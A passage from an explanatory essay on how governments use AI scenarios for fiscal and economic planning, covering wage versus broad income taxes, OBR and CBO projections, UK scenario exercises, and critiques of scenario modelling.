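| 6% tax on all income | 6.1% | 6.5% | 7.9% |

The broader tax raises at least as much in every scenario, so a government could adopt it without deciding which scenario to believe. But investors can move capital abroad more easily than workers can move, and a tax on profits may discourage the investment that growth depends on. The test covers only scenarios in which the labour share falls. If human work became the scarce input and the labour share rose to 65 percent while GDP rose by 5 percent, the wage tax would raise 6.8 percent and the broader tax 6.3 percent.

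In a starker version of this test for the UK, the OBR supposed that AI halves wages and salaries from 40 to 20 percent of GDP by 2075–76 without changing GDP. The average tax rate is 46 percent on wages and 27 percent on profits, so moving 20 percent of GDP from wages to profits loses 20 × 0.19, or 3.8 percent of GDP in tax. The OBR calls the scenario highly stylised and places it at the upper end of the published range, but it shows that AI could damage public finances even if growth doesn't change.

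Officials also need signs of when to change course. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) suggests watching research breakthroughs, the performance of new AI products, how widely firms use them, and financial markets. Share prices and interest rates are noisy, but they respond to expectations, so they may move before output does.

### Who plans this way

UK institutions have gone furthest in using scenarios for planning. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for officials to test policies against. The futures combine six uncertainties, including AI's capability, adoption and effect on jobs. AI progresses at the same pace in two of them, but in one, people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms, while in the other, AI displaces many workers and most of the profits go overseas. The office gives no likelihoods,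 and it leaves out any UK policy response so that departments can add their own.

The AI Economics Institute, which the Treasury and the science department run jointly, plans to connect such stories to economic models. The UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026) says the institute will collect evidence on AI's effects in the UK and build models and scenarios that make policy conclusions "robust to the uncertainty that remains". It will work with the Bank of England, among others. Its chair, according to the MIT Stone Center, is the Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson. Sada El-Balad's *مخاوف فقدان الوظائف تدفع بريطانيا لدراسة فرض ضريبة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report citing the Daily Telegraph, describes early discussions among officials and academics at the institute about shifting taxes from labour to capital.

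The Bank of England uses scenarios to look for risks to the financial system. Its staff run simulations to see whether AI agents that trade in financial markets might all sell at once, and they estimate what a sharp fall in the price of AI-related assets would do to the economy. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden described this work in a letter to members of parliament. The Insider's *Банк Англии смоделировал обвал рынков из-за скоординированного поведения ИИ-агентов* summarises the letter in Russian.

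Budget offices usually need one central projection, because politicians set targets against it. OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) therefore gives a central forecast and then varies it. Productivity growth half a percentage point above the forecast could reduce annual government borrowing by £50 billion, and growth half a point below it could increase borrowing by £40 billion.

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) instead builds AI into its baseline. CBO (2026) projects potential growth of 2.1 percent a year to 2030 and 1.8 percent after that. According to AEI, that baseline assumes AI adds 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth. Over ten years, a boost that small lowers the debt ratio by about one point, before counting extra tax revenue. The think tank Third Way likewise concludes that AI is unlikely to change the course of US debt much, because an ageing population and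 spending commitments drive the debt.

### Objections and replies

Critics of scenario exercises object that exact figures make guesses look like measurements. Korinek and colleagues report a GDP gain of 32.4 percent in the extreme scenario, but changing only the assumed supply of capital produces gains from 21 to 43 percent. The average wage ranges from 9 percent below the no-AI path to 30 percent above it, so the model can't establish whether the average worker gains. The UK government also says that results from existing models can be "highly sensitive" to untested assumptions. The usual reply is that a vague statement such as "AI will transform the economy" relies on the same guesses without stating them. That justifies publishing a model but not reporting its results to a decimal place, so planners should use the range.

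Scenarios can also narrow people's thinking. A reader who sees a modest, a substantial and an extreme case may take the middle one as the forecast, although nobody has said it is the most likely. Letting people enter their own assumptions, as Anthropic does on its website, reduces this problem, but they can still vary only what the model includes. Planners can go further by writing a scenario in which their preferred policy fails, like the one above with a rising labour share.

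Leaving out probabilities also makes it harder to decide on expensive policies. The Government Office for Science argues that when even the range of outcomes is unknown, calculating probabilities can't remove the uncertainty. Planning without them is reasonable for cheap precautions, such as ensuring unemployment offices could handle three times as many claims. But a government can't sensibly decide whether to prepare transfers worth 9 percent of GDP without some view on whether the extreme scenario has a 1 percent or a 30 percent chance.

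Many growth scenarios also assume that growth will be smooth. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), a column by an Oxford academic, argues that AI could slow growth, because data centres raise energy prices, longer lives add to the cost of care, and a market crash would hit savings and confidence. The column is less convincing when it dismisses the gains. It calculates that doubling productivity in a fifth of the economy would raise output by "only 20 percent", but over ten years that would add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the US rate.

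Planners can add shocks to their scenarios. In its UK debt projections, the OBR assumes that a major shock occurs every nine years on average and adds about 10 percent of GDP to debt. Five such shocks would add about 50 percentage points by 2075–76. A shock caused by AI is harder to include, because its timing and size depend on the same assumptions as the scenario's growth rate.

Finally, the people who write scenarios may benefit from particular results. Anthropic sells AI, and governments like growth rates that make deficits shrink. Outside review helps somewhat. After economists commented on a draft of its model, Anthropic added two effects they said were missing. AI may raise the returns to capital, and wages in the most affected occupations may fall behind others. Both effects make the results look worse for many workers, which is some evidence that the reviewers had influence. Independence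 offers stronger protection. The OBR publishes a log of its contacts with ministers and takes responsibility for its own forecasts, so a government that prefers a higher growth rate has to argue for it in public.
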